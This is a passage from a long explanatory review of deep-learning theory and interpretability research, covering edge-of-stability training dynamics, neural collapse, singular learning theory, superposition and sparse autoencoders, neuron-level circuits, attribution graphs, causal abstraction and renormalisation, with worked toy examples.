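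That guess is wrong. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, using all the images at every step. The learning rate was 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time. After about 215 steps the loss jumped, but it then kept falling overall, with frequent small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

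In another run, the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern across many architectures and tasks. The pattern is also hard to avoid by taking smaller steps. In one standard image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009.

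The loss ½yx² illustrates why the swings don't grow forever. It is a valley whose curvature in the x direction is y. Its derivative with respect to y is ½x², which is positive whenever x isn't zero, so gradient descent lowers y while the weights swing in the x direction. This flattens the valley until the swings die down.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues developed this idea into a quantitative theory in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). They averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which they call a central flow. The derivation is informal, but the flow accurately predicts the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures over long training runs. The loss along the central flow falls steadily even when the measured loss is rising, so it is a better measure of progress.

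There are two large gaps. First, engineers nearly always compute each step from a small batch of examples, and then the sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value. Second, nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks, although theorists have proved that it does in deep linear ones. The rise gets weaker as networks get wider and vanishes in the lazy limit, so the limit that is easiest to solve leaves out the rise seen in ordinary networks.

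### Neural collapse in the last layer

A different regularity appears in the final hidden layer of image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven datasets, and kept going long after the networks had classified practically all the training images correctly. Four things happened together:

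- The activations for training images of the same class drew together until they almost coincided.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equal in length and spread as far apart as possible.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision came down to choosing the class with the nearest average.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). The averages for three classes end up 120° apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and those for the ten classes of CIFAR10 end up about 96° apart. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have since shown that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss if training also slightly penalises large weights.

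Of all these results, neural collapse comes closest to describing what a realistic trained network computes. Ten vectors and the rule "pick the nearest" are enough to describe the last step of a CIFAR10 classifier. But the earlier layers must map two very different photographs of dogs to nearly the same point, and neural collapse does not explain how they do it.

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each word-piece that might come next. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in 230 small language models with up to 205 million weights. The models were trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 word-pieces. Their final activations had at most 1,024 numbers each, and a perfectly even arrangement of C classes needs at least C − 1, so full collapse was impossible. The same text can also continue in different ways. More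 than half of the training sequences began "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continued with a comma.

The models moved partway toward collapse. As they got larger and trained longer, activations of the same class drew closer together and the class averages spread out more evenly, but the output weights did not line up any better with the averages. Models that had collapsed further also predicted text better, even when they differed only in their random starting weights and data order.

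### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, is an attempt to connect training with what forms inside the network. As *The Loss Kernel* (2025) explains, a model is singular, very roughly, when different weights can give the same function, and practically all neural networks are. The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how many weights the data effectively fix. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) defines it by the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. This volume shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. In our two-weight network, the pairs with ab = s have zero loss and form a curve. The pairs with loss below ε form a strip around the curve, with width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If the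 data had fixed both weights, the region would be a small disc with area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1.

Researchers hope that this geometry reflects the network's internal structure, so that a change in λ during training would show when a new mechanism was forming. They can measure λ automatically for each part of a network, whereas interpretability researchers have to work out mechanisms by hand. However, *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that most of the theory concerns Bayesian inference, which tracks a probability distribution over all possible weights, and gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable ones. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists several experiments in which the ideas have carried over to ordinary training. But *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter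 Scale* acknowledges that geometry alone cannot reveal which computation has changed. To check whether these measurements add anything to simpler measures of curvature, researchers still have to compute both.

### How far the reply succeeds

The theory of training covers more than single neurons. For linear and lazy networks, it fully describes the function that the trained network computes. The strengths of the components determine a linear network's output for every input. A lazy network's output depends on how closely the new input resembles each training example, as measured by the kernel.

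Language models are neither linear nor, for most of their training, lazy. Simon and colleagues say that theorists have solved various special cases that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, but have no general framework for them. For realistic networks we mostly have laws about aggregates, and the more general such a law is, the less we can learn from it about any one network. For example, every network trained on full batches at a learning rate of 0.01 may end up with a sharpness near 200, whatever its task. We can't use any of the results above to find out whether a language model adds numbers digit by digit or has memorised the sums. We'd have to look inside the model.

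A 2026 review of the paper on an AI forum made a related complaint, that Simon and colleagues had made a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. Learning mechanics isn't meant to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned or to help anyone audit it, so even complete success would fall short of the "theory of deep learning" in the title. The reviewer added that theorists had mostly explained phenomena that were already known, which is fair for neural collapse and the edge of stability but less so for central flows, which predict the course of long training runs in detail.

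The two sides disagree less about scope than they seem to. Simon and colleagues write that a mechanics of learning would be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own", and they propose dividing the work with interpretability researchers. Those researchers assume, for example, that features correspond to directions in activation space and that only a few matter for any given input. Learning mechanics could make such assumptions precise and work out when they hold. It could also explain why particular mechanisms form, as evolution does for the structures that biologists find. So far this is mostly a plan, and Simon and colleagues still list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem.

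### The call for a theory of data

Theorists of training have built sophisticated mathematics but still struggle to connect it with leading language models. One commenter on the review instead took this as a sign that the complexity that matters is in the data. Writing Ruby code is clearly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks. The commenter also cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. A model that does well on new tasks must therefore be using some structure that they share with its training data.

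The reviewer replied that, by the same theorems, the learner matters just as much, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data should succeed if the theory of training had failed, and why we should expect either to give an adequate explanation. Simon and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argue that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a model learns it, and they count both as part of learning mechanics.

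Two of the experiments we have seen support them. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only the labels, accuracy on new images fell to chance. In the student–teacher experiment, the data stayed the same, and changing only the scale of the output determined whether the student found the teacher's three directions. Explaining both results requires a theory that covers both the data and the learner.

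The solved models also give some idea of what to look for. A linear network learns only the correlations between inputs and outputs in its data. Simon and colleagues suspect that realistic networks may also learn from a fairly small set of statistics, and they ask which ones. For now, theorists often use artificial data, such as random inputs for which the right answer depends on only one or a few directions. Another reviewer, who works on learning mechanics and liked the paper, considered the one-direction version the closest thing to a theory of data so far, but had not yet found a satisfying theory. For text, we know a few general regularities, such as Zipf's law, which says that word frequencies follow a power law, but these don't come close to explaining why Ruby is like Python.

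## The view that understanding will be built up from neurons and features

Simon and colleagues would leave the question of what a particular network has learned to mechanistic interpretability. Many researchers in that field hope to understand whole networks by starting with the smallest parts. They want to find parts with recognisable meanings, trace how those parts affect one another, and only then look for larger structure. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes how this might work but calls almost everything in the essay extremely speculative.

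### The case for starting small

Olah concedes that this is a strange place to start, since single neurons are far from the questions people care about. But researchers who start from those questions can easily find evidence for a wrong idea. Suppose someone suspects that a certain layer of an image network detects dogs' heads, and tests this by training a simple classifier on the layer's activations. The classifier may succeed even if the layer has no such detector. The network has earlier detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and the classifier can predict a dog's head very well from a weighted sum of these, even though the network itself hasn't yet combined them.

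When a circuit is small enough, a claim about what it does is a mathematical statement that anyone can check, as with the exclusive-or networks. Olah doesn't expect researchers to stay at this level. Programmers, similarly, rarely think in machine instructions but can always go back to them to check a claim.

Researchers have already found some larger structure in image networks. Neurons that detect the same pattern at different angles form a family, and the weights between families vary with the angle in a regular way, so one description with the angle as a variable can replace many separate ones. Language models seem to have families too, such as neurons for a given word in a given language. A family that covered 1,000 words in 20 languages would have 20,000 members but only two variables, the word and the language.

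Olah's best example of a small mechanism with large effects is the induction head, which continues repeated text. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt" and makes "Sally" more likely. Induction heads can cause a visible bump in a language model's loss curve during training. They probably also explain a lump in the original scaling-law measurements, at the point where the best networks went from one layer to two. Olah compares such irregularities to the failure of the ideal gas law when a gas condenses. The finer-grained theory would need to predict these exceptions.

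In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, we can match each drop in the loss to a component the network was learning. Olah speculates that a list of circuits, with their dependencies and how much each lowers the loss, might let us do the same for language models and also explain scaling laws. But his essay has only one example of this kind, and nobody has such a list.

### Superposition

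To follow this plan, researchers first have to decide whether the parts should be neurons, the obvious choice, or something else. In InceptionV1, an image network, one neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they found so many that Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to study.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction 120° from the other two:

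v₁ = (1, 0)
v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Under neural collapse, the averages of three classes point in these same directions. The first number in each pair is the activation of the first neuron, which responds to all three features. To read a feature back, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adds the results. For v₁ with itself this gives 1. For v₁ with v₂ it gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5, and every other pair of features also overlaps by −0.5.

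| Features present | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present. If two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. It therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 of every 10,000 inputs. Most concepts are rare in text, and a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a great many directions that overlap much less than these three do.

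### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that they train on recorded activations. In the form that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe, it turns a vector of activations x into a much longer vector f. It then uses f to rebuild x as closely as it can:

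f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)
rebuilt x = Vf + b

W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each number in f is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of V is that feature's direction. Training brings the rebuilt version closer to x while holding nearly all the numbers in f at zero, either by penalising large values or by keeping only the few largest.

For our two neurons, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the rows of W and the columns of V, and set the constants to zero. The activations (1, 0) then give f = (1, 0, 0), and the autoencoder rebuilds them exactly. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the autoencoder identifies both features but rebuilds the activations at half their size. A real autoencoder also makes errors, and it has to learn the directions from the activations alone.

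In 2023 Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers soon applied it to leading models, which had far too many features for people to read, so they began asking a language model to describe each feature from examples of text that activate it. They then test whether a model given only the description can predict where the feature is active.

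In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues checked whether good scores on this test depend on anything a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Random models can't predict text, but features from the largest one scored about as well as those from its trained counterpart. The gap was wider for small models. In a control experiment that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

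One possible reason is that text is already sparse. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates only on the word "serendipitous". The description of that feature would be accurate and easy to confirm, but the network wouldn't have learned anything. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one or a few. So sparse autoencoders can find features that a network has learned, but a good interpretability score isn't enough to identify them.

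### The return to neurons

Researchers train the extra network to find units of analysis other than neurons. Another way to check its features is to retrain it from different random starting weights and see which ones reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this with pairs of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer of neurons does to its input. When each transcoder had about a million candidate features, only about 22,000 features from one run reappeared in the other, and nearly half of those matched single neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, features that matched single neurons accounted for about half of the activity in late layers.

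Arora and colleagues had already shown that neurons work well for tracing circuits. They looked for the neurons that make the language model Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". To test a candidate set, they fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and measured how much of the preference for "are" remained. Suppose the preference is 4 units in the full model and 0 with every neuron fixed. If it is 3.8 with only the candidates free, the set scores 3.8/4 = 0.95. About 200 neurons achieved a nearly perfect score, and sparse autoencoders needed about as many features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

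In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make the original case for superposition, withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the feature in unrelated neurons for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

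The essay's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. Each neuron in such a model passes one weighted sum through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

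Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one calls a single job. Even a high share of single-job poles doesn't rule out superposition. We designed our two-neuron layer to use superposition, but three of its four poles have one job each. Only feature 1 makes the first neuron positive, only feature 2 makes the second neuron positive, and only feature 3 makes the second neuron negative. Cammarata puts more weight on whether the things that share a neuron are related. A well-documented circuit in which later neurons recover a feature from a mixture of unrelated features would count against the essay, and Cammarata knows of no published example.

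Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Cammarata's company, Goodfire, followed with a more systematic test. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* lists three results that would have counted against neurons: neurons rarely having identifiable roles, neurons responding to inputs too varied for any short description, and descriptions being too vague to predict when neurons activate. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts", which sends each word-piece to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a model given only a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

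These results are harder to dismiss than an audit, but the first wouldn't expose superposition in our example either. If we set the weaker of the two activations to zero each time, the correct feature still has the highest reading. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's strongest activations serve a few purposes that can be described briefly.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to a running total that all later layers can use. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words and checked the translations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper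 and for the Gospel of John, so it looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Output vectors that often mixed unrelated words, or whose meaning changed from layer to layer, would have counted against this view. But a clear output doesn't make a neuron predictable. To know when this neuron will add "John", we still need to know about both password crackers and Gospels. Trained tools also keep some practical advantages. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

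Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the best evidence that some superposition remains. They looked for features dedicated to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on text containing the phrase, while the best neuron did so for almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%. They also gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate. In the layer they examined, three neurons with several meanings each were active, but none was dedicated to "red". Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself uses such features, and they still regard neurons as a better starting point than most researchers had assumed. Neurons now look like good units for common concepts and strong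 activations, but much less reliable for rare concepts.

### Tracing the steps with attribution graphs

To explain an answer, researchers also have to find out how the parts work together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph with the active features as nodes and their influence on one another as arrows. They removed the least important nodes, grouped features with related meanings by hand, and tested the result by changing features inside the original model.

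One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

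Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Researchers trying to explain the model from its training objective might not have thought to look for these features.

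These are selected successes. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The companion methods paper, in Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, describes several things that the graphs leave out. The graphs treat attention, which moves information between words, as given. For the "Aunt Sally" passage, the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show the induction head at all, an explanation that researchers could find with older methods. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain attention in terms of features.

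The transcoder also makes errors, which appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. When the researchers scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names switch off. To explain why it invents an answer, researchers have to work out why those features stayed inactive.

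### From parts to a whole network

Going from parts to whole is easy in the tent network, because an account of two neurons extends to all twenty once somebody notices the repetition. Nobody has found anything so regular in a language model, and most attempts at a complete account have been for tiny networks, such as those trained on modular addition.

Language models also have far more parts to put together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word-piece fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a single clear function, there would be about 40 billion pairs to consider. The study doesn't test Cammarata's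 90% figure, but a planned labelling study will.

Small errors also accumulate, so a chain of features can be a poor guide to the model even when each link is roughly right. The methods paper compares changes made inside the transcoder-based model with the same changes made inside the original. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Shortening a graph can also make it less complete. On one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score, which measures how much of the important influence comes from features rather than errors, from 0.87 to 0.70.

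Olah eventually wants to support safety claims, such as that a model will never lie, and suggests that a complete set of features might make it possible to check all of a model's behaviour. But most of the evidence comes from ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for unusual prompts, where unexpected behaviour is most likely to appear. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only very modest evidence that it was safe. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards nearer-term safety work.

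Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion fuzzy. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are directions that add together, but a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the network computes with those directions. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a method's results against.

The rules for combining parts are just as unsettled. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues used their own judgment to group features as "Texas", and the swap to California suggests that they chose well. But one feature in the group activates on text about Texan law and government. That didn't matter when the question was about a capital city. It could matter in another prompt, and the grouping might then be wrong.

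## The search for macro-level variables: causal abstraction and renormalisation

Some researchers think the theory of neural networks lacks rules for combining small parts into larger ones. They want a theory of levels, from which we could work out which summary variables describe a trained network and when we can safely ignore the rest.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the variables that matter are generally not neurons or weights, so researchers have to propose candidate variables and then look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

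Researchers have borrowed two methods for this from other fields. Causal abstraction, from the study of cause and effect, tests a summary already proposed. Renormalisation, from physics, produces summaries by removing detail step by step.

### Testing a summary by swapping activations

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third. To find out whether the network does the same, we can proceed as follows:

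1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, a set of variables with equations for what depends on what. Here S = x + y, and the output is S + z.
2. Choose which of the network's activations correspond to each variable, and how to translate them into its values. The summary ignores any activations left over.
3. Run the network on two inputs, say (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Then run it on the first input again, but replace the activations for S with those from the second input. This swap is an interchange intervention.
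4. Make the same change in the causal model. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so the model's output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The network should now output 12 too.

The causal model is an abstraction of the network if the results match for every pair of inputs and every variable. More generally, changing the network and then translating its activations must give the same values as translating the change first and then making it in the model.

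Here are two small networks that both add three non-negative numbers:

Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(z), output = h₁ + h₂

Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y + z), output = h₁ + h₂

In network A, swapping h₁ gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts. In network B, swapping h₁ gives 4 + 5 = 9, which doesn't match the prediction. Swapping h₂ in network B gives 1 + 11 = 12, but this match is a coincidence. If we change the second input to (4, 5, 7), the hypothesis still predicts 12, but the same swap gives 1 + 12 = 13. One successful swap therefore proves little, so researchers usually try many and report the percentage that match the hypothesis's predictions, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

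The test also detects information that a network contains but doesn't use. Suppose we add a third neuron to network B that computes ReLU(x + y) but has an outgoing weight of zero. A classifier trained on the activations could recover x + y perfectly, but swapping the neuron's activation would leave the output at 6. Geiger and colleagues make the same argument against relying on such classifiers.

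A summary can even predict every output and still fail. This network returns the larger of two positive numbers:

output = ½[ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x + y)]

We might summarise the network's first two neurons with a yes-or-no variable for whether x is larger than y. The rule "if yes, output x; if no, output y" gives the right output for every input. But if we substitute those neurons' activations from the input (8, 3) into a run on (1, 2), the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 3) = 4, whereas the rule predicts 1. The neurons carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, so the rule doesn't describe how the network computes its output.

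### What the test finds in trained networks

In a trained network, a variable may correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to a separate set of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to cover this case. In one example, two neurons store two on-off inputs after a rotation of 20°, so each neuron depends on both inputs. Swapping the value of either neuron would therefore affect both stored inputs. If we undo the rotation first, we can swap one input without changing the other, then rotate back.

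Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this method to GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, after fine-tuning it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. In each layer, they searched for a set of 256 directions that behaved like a chosen variable under swaps.

Up to layer 4, they could find x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, x + y fitted better than x + z or y + z, probably because the model processes the input from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But x + y matched only some of the swaps, so "add the first two, then the third" only partly describes this model. The total passed perfectly at every layer, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because swapping everything that determines the answer is bound to produce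 the other input's answer.

Pîslar and colleagues responded by using different causal models for different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained. The combined model did better than any single one, but explaining more inputs meant explaining them less accurately. If no single causal model neatly summarises how a language model adds three small numbers, its other abilities will probably be even harder to summarise.

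Causal abstraction also doesn't give us a way to choose which summary to try, and the test can become trivial if we allow a complicated enough translation from activations to variables. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an algorithm can find suitable variables without a starting hypothesis. The proof assumes that each of these variables has some low-level variables that only it influences, and some that influence only it. Superposition, in which a neuron may respond to many features, could easily break that assumption.

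### How renormalisation removes detail

Renormalisation has two steps, coarse-graining and rescaling, which physicists repeat many times. We can see how it works with a long row of independent random numbers from the same distribution. To coarse-grain the row, we replace each neighbouring pair with its sum, which leaves half as many numbers. The sums vary more than the original numbers did, so we rescale them by dividing by √2 to restore the original variance. We then repeat both steps on the new row.

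| Property of the distribution | Effect of one step | Effect of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| average | multiplied by √2 | multiplied by 1,024 |
| variance | unchanged | unchanged |
| skewness (lopsidedness) | divided by √2 | divided by 1,024 |
| excess kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) | divided by 2 | divided by 1,048,576 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same. Here the average is relevant, the variance is marginal, and the skewness and kurtosis are irrelevant. After 20 steps, each number summarises about a million of the originals, and the average and variance are nearly enough to describe the distribution. Rows that started with very different distributions end up with almost the same bell curve. Physicists call this universality, and it is why they can often predict how a material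 behaves without knowing much about its atoms.

The numbers in our row were independent, so it didn't matter which ones we paired. Atoms in a magnet do affect one another, but mostly their neighbours, so physicists group the ones that are close together. Neurons in a layer have no such neighbours, and we saw earlier that they can swap places without changing the network's function.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to build interpretability tools on renormalisation. They acknowledge the difficulty of defining "nearby", which could mean neighbouring words in a text or inputs that the network treats as similar. They also say that the principle for rescaling in networks is still unknown.

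### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the scales that a model uses from those that a tool imposes. Their clearest example of the first kind is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. The overall composition forms while the image is still very noisy, and textures and edges appear later, so the noise level acts as a scale. A language model seems to track slowly changing features, such as topic and speaker, alongside fast-changing ones such as grammar, but nobody trained it to separate them.

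Researchers set the scale of a sparse autoencoder's description when they choose its number of features. With few features, it may find one for "scientist", and with more, it may find separate ones for Einstein and Turing. A good tool would stop at the finest distinctions the model has learned, but researchers currently choose the number of features without knowing how fine those distinctions are.

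The programme's main goal is separation of scales, a guarantee that the details we drop cannot change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. That is much stronger than showing that they usually don't matter. Suppose a network's output is

3c + 1,000 × ReLU(r − 0.99)

where c is the summary variable we keep and r is a detail that takes values evenly between 0 and 1. If we drop the second term, the output changes by only 0.05 on average, and in 99% of cases it doesn't change at all. But when r = 1 it changes by 10. Tigges and colleagues' test of removing weak activations also measured an average over many inputs, so it can't rule out a detail like r. Physicists know a related problem as a "dangerously irrelevant" variable, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list it among the ways their approach could fail.

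The programme is still mostly a plan. Its proposers hope to develop a toy model of renormalisation in networks and then a general tool, much as a toy model of superposition led to sparse autoencoders. They expect guarantees to hold first in simple cases and say the guarantees may weaken in realistic ones.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, carry out both steps for networks close to the lazy regime. The kernel of such a network splits into components of different strengths λ. With P training examples and a noise level κ, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + κ/P) of each component of the target function. If κ/P is 0.01, it learns 99% of a component with λ = 1 but only 1% of one with λ = 0.0001. The researchers therefore use strength in place of distance, removing the weakest components first and rescaling the others.

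Peraza Coppola and colleagues found that, given enough data, certain nonlinear effects become irrelevant in the physicists' sense. Their theory predicts how the error falls as the training data grow, but it doesn't describe the steps of a trained network's computation. They also stress that there is no agreed notion of scale for data or models.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) coarse-grains neurons directly to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. The method combines 500 neurons into 250 blocks and tracks two numbers that summarise the connections between them. Both turned out to be relevant, but the researchers had decided in advance to track only those two, so the result doesn't show that everything else about the network is irrelevant.

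### A macro variable predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) got a more convincing result by starting from the training data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they worked out what an ideal predictor would need to track, then looked for it in trained networks.

One example is a source that endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first digit is a 1. Before seeing it, the observer had a ⅓ chance of seeing the fixed 1 and a ⅓ × ½ = ⅙ chance of seeing a random 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives probability ⅔ to the random digit coming next and ⅓ to the fixed 0.

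If a 0 follows, the same calculation gives the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 each a ½ probability of coming next. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start. But the observer now knows more, because that digit will reveal the position in the pattern.

These probabilities are the observer's belief state. Shai and colleagues reasoned that a network trained only to predict the next symbol would need all of this information, including distinctions that don't affect the next symbol, because they may affect later ones. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, so the theory predicts a definite arrangement of points for each data source.

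For one source with three hidden states, the predicted arrangement was a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer on the source's output and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional pattern in those activations that matched the fractal.

Regression can sometimes find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

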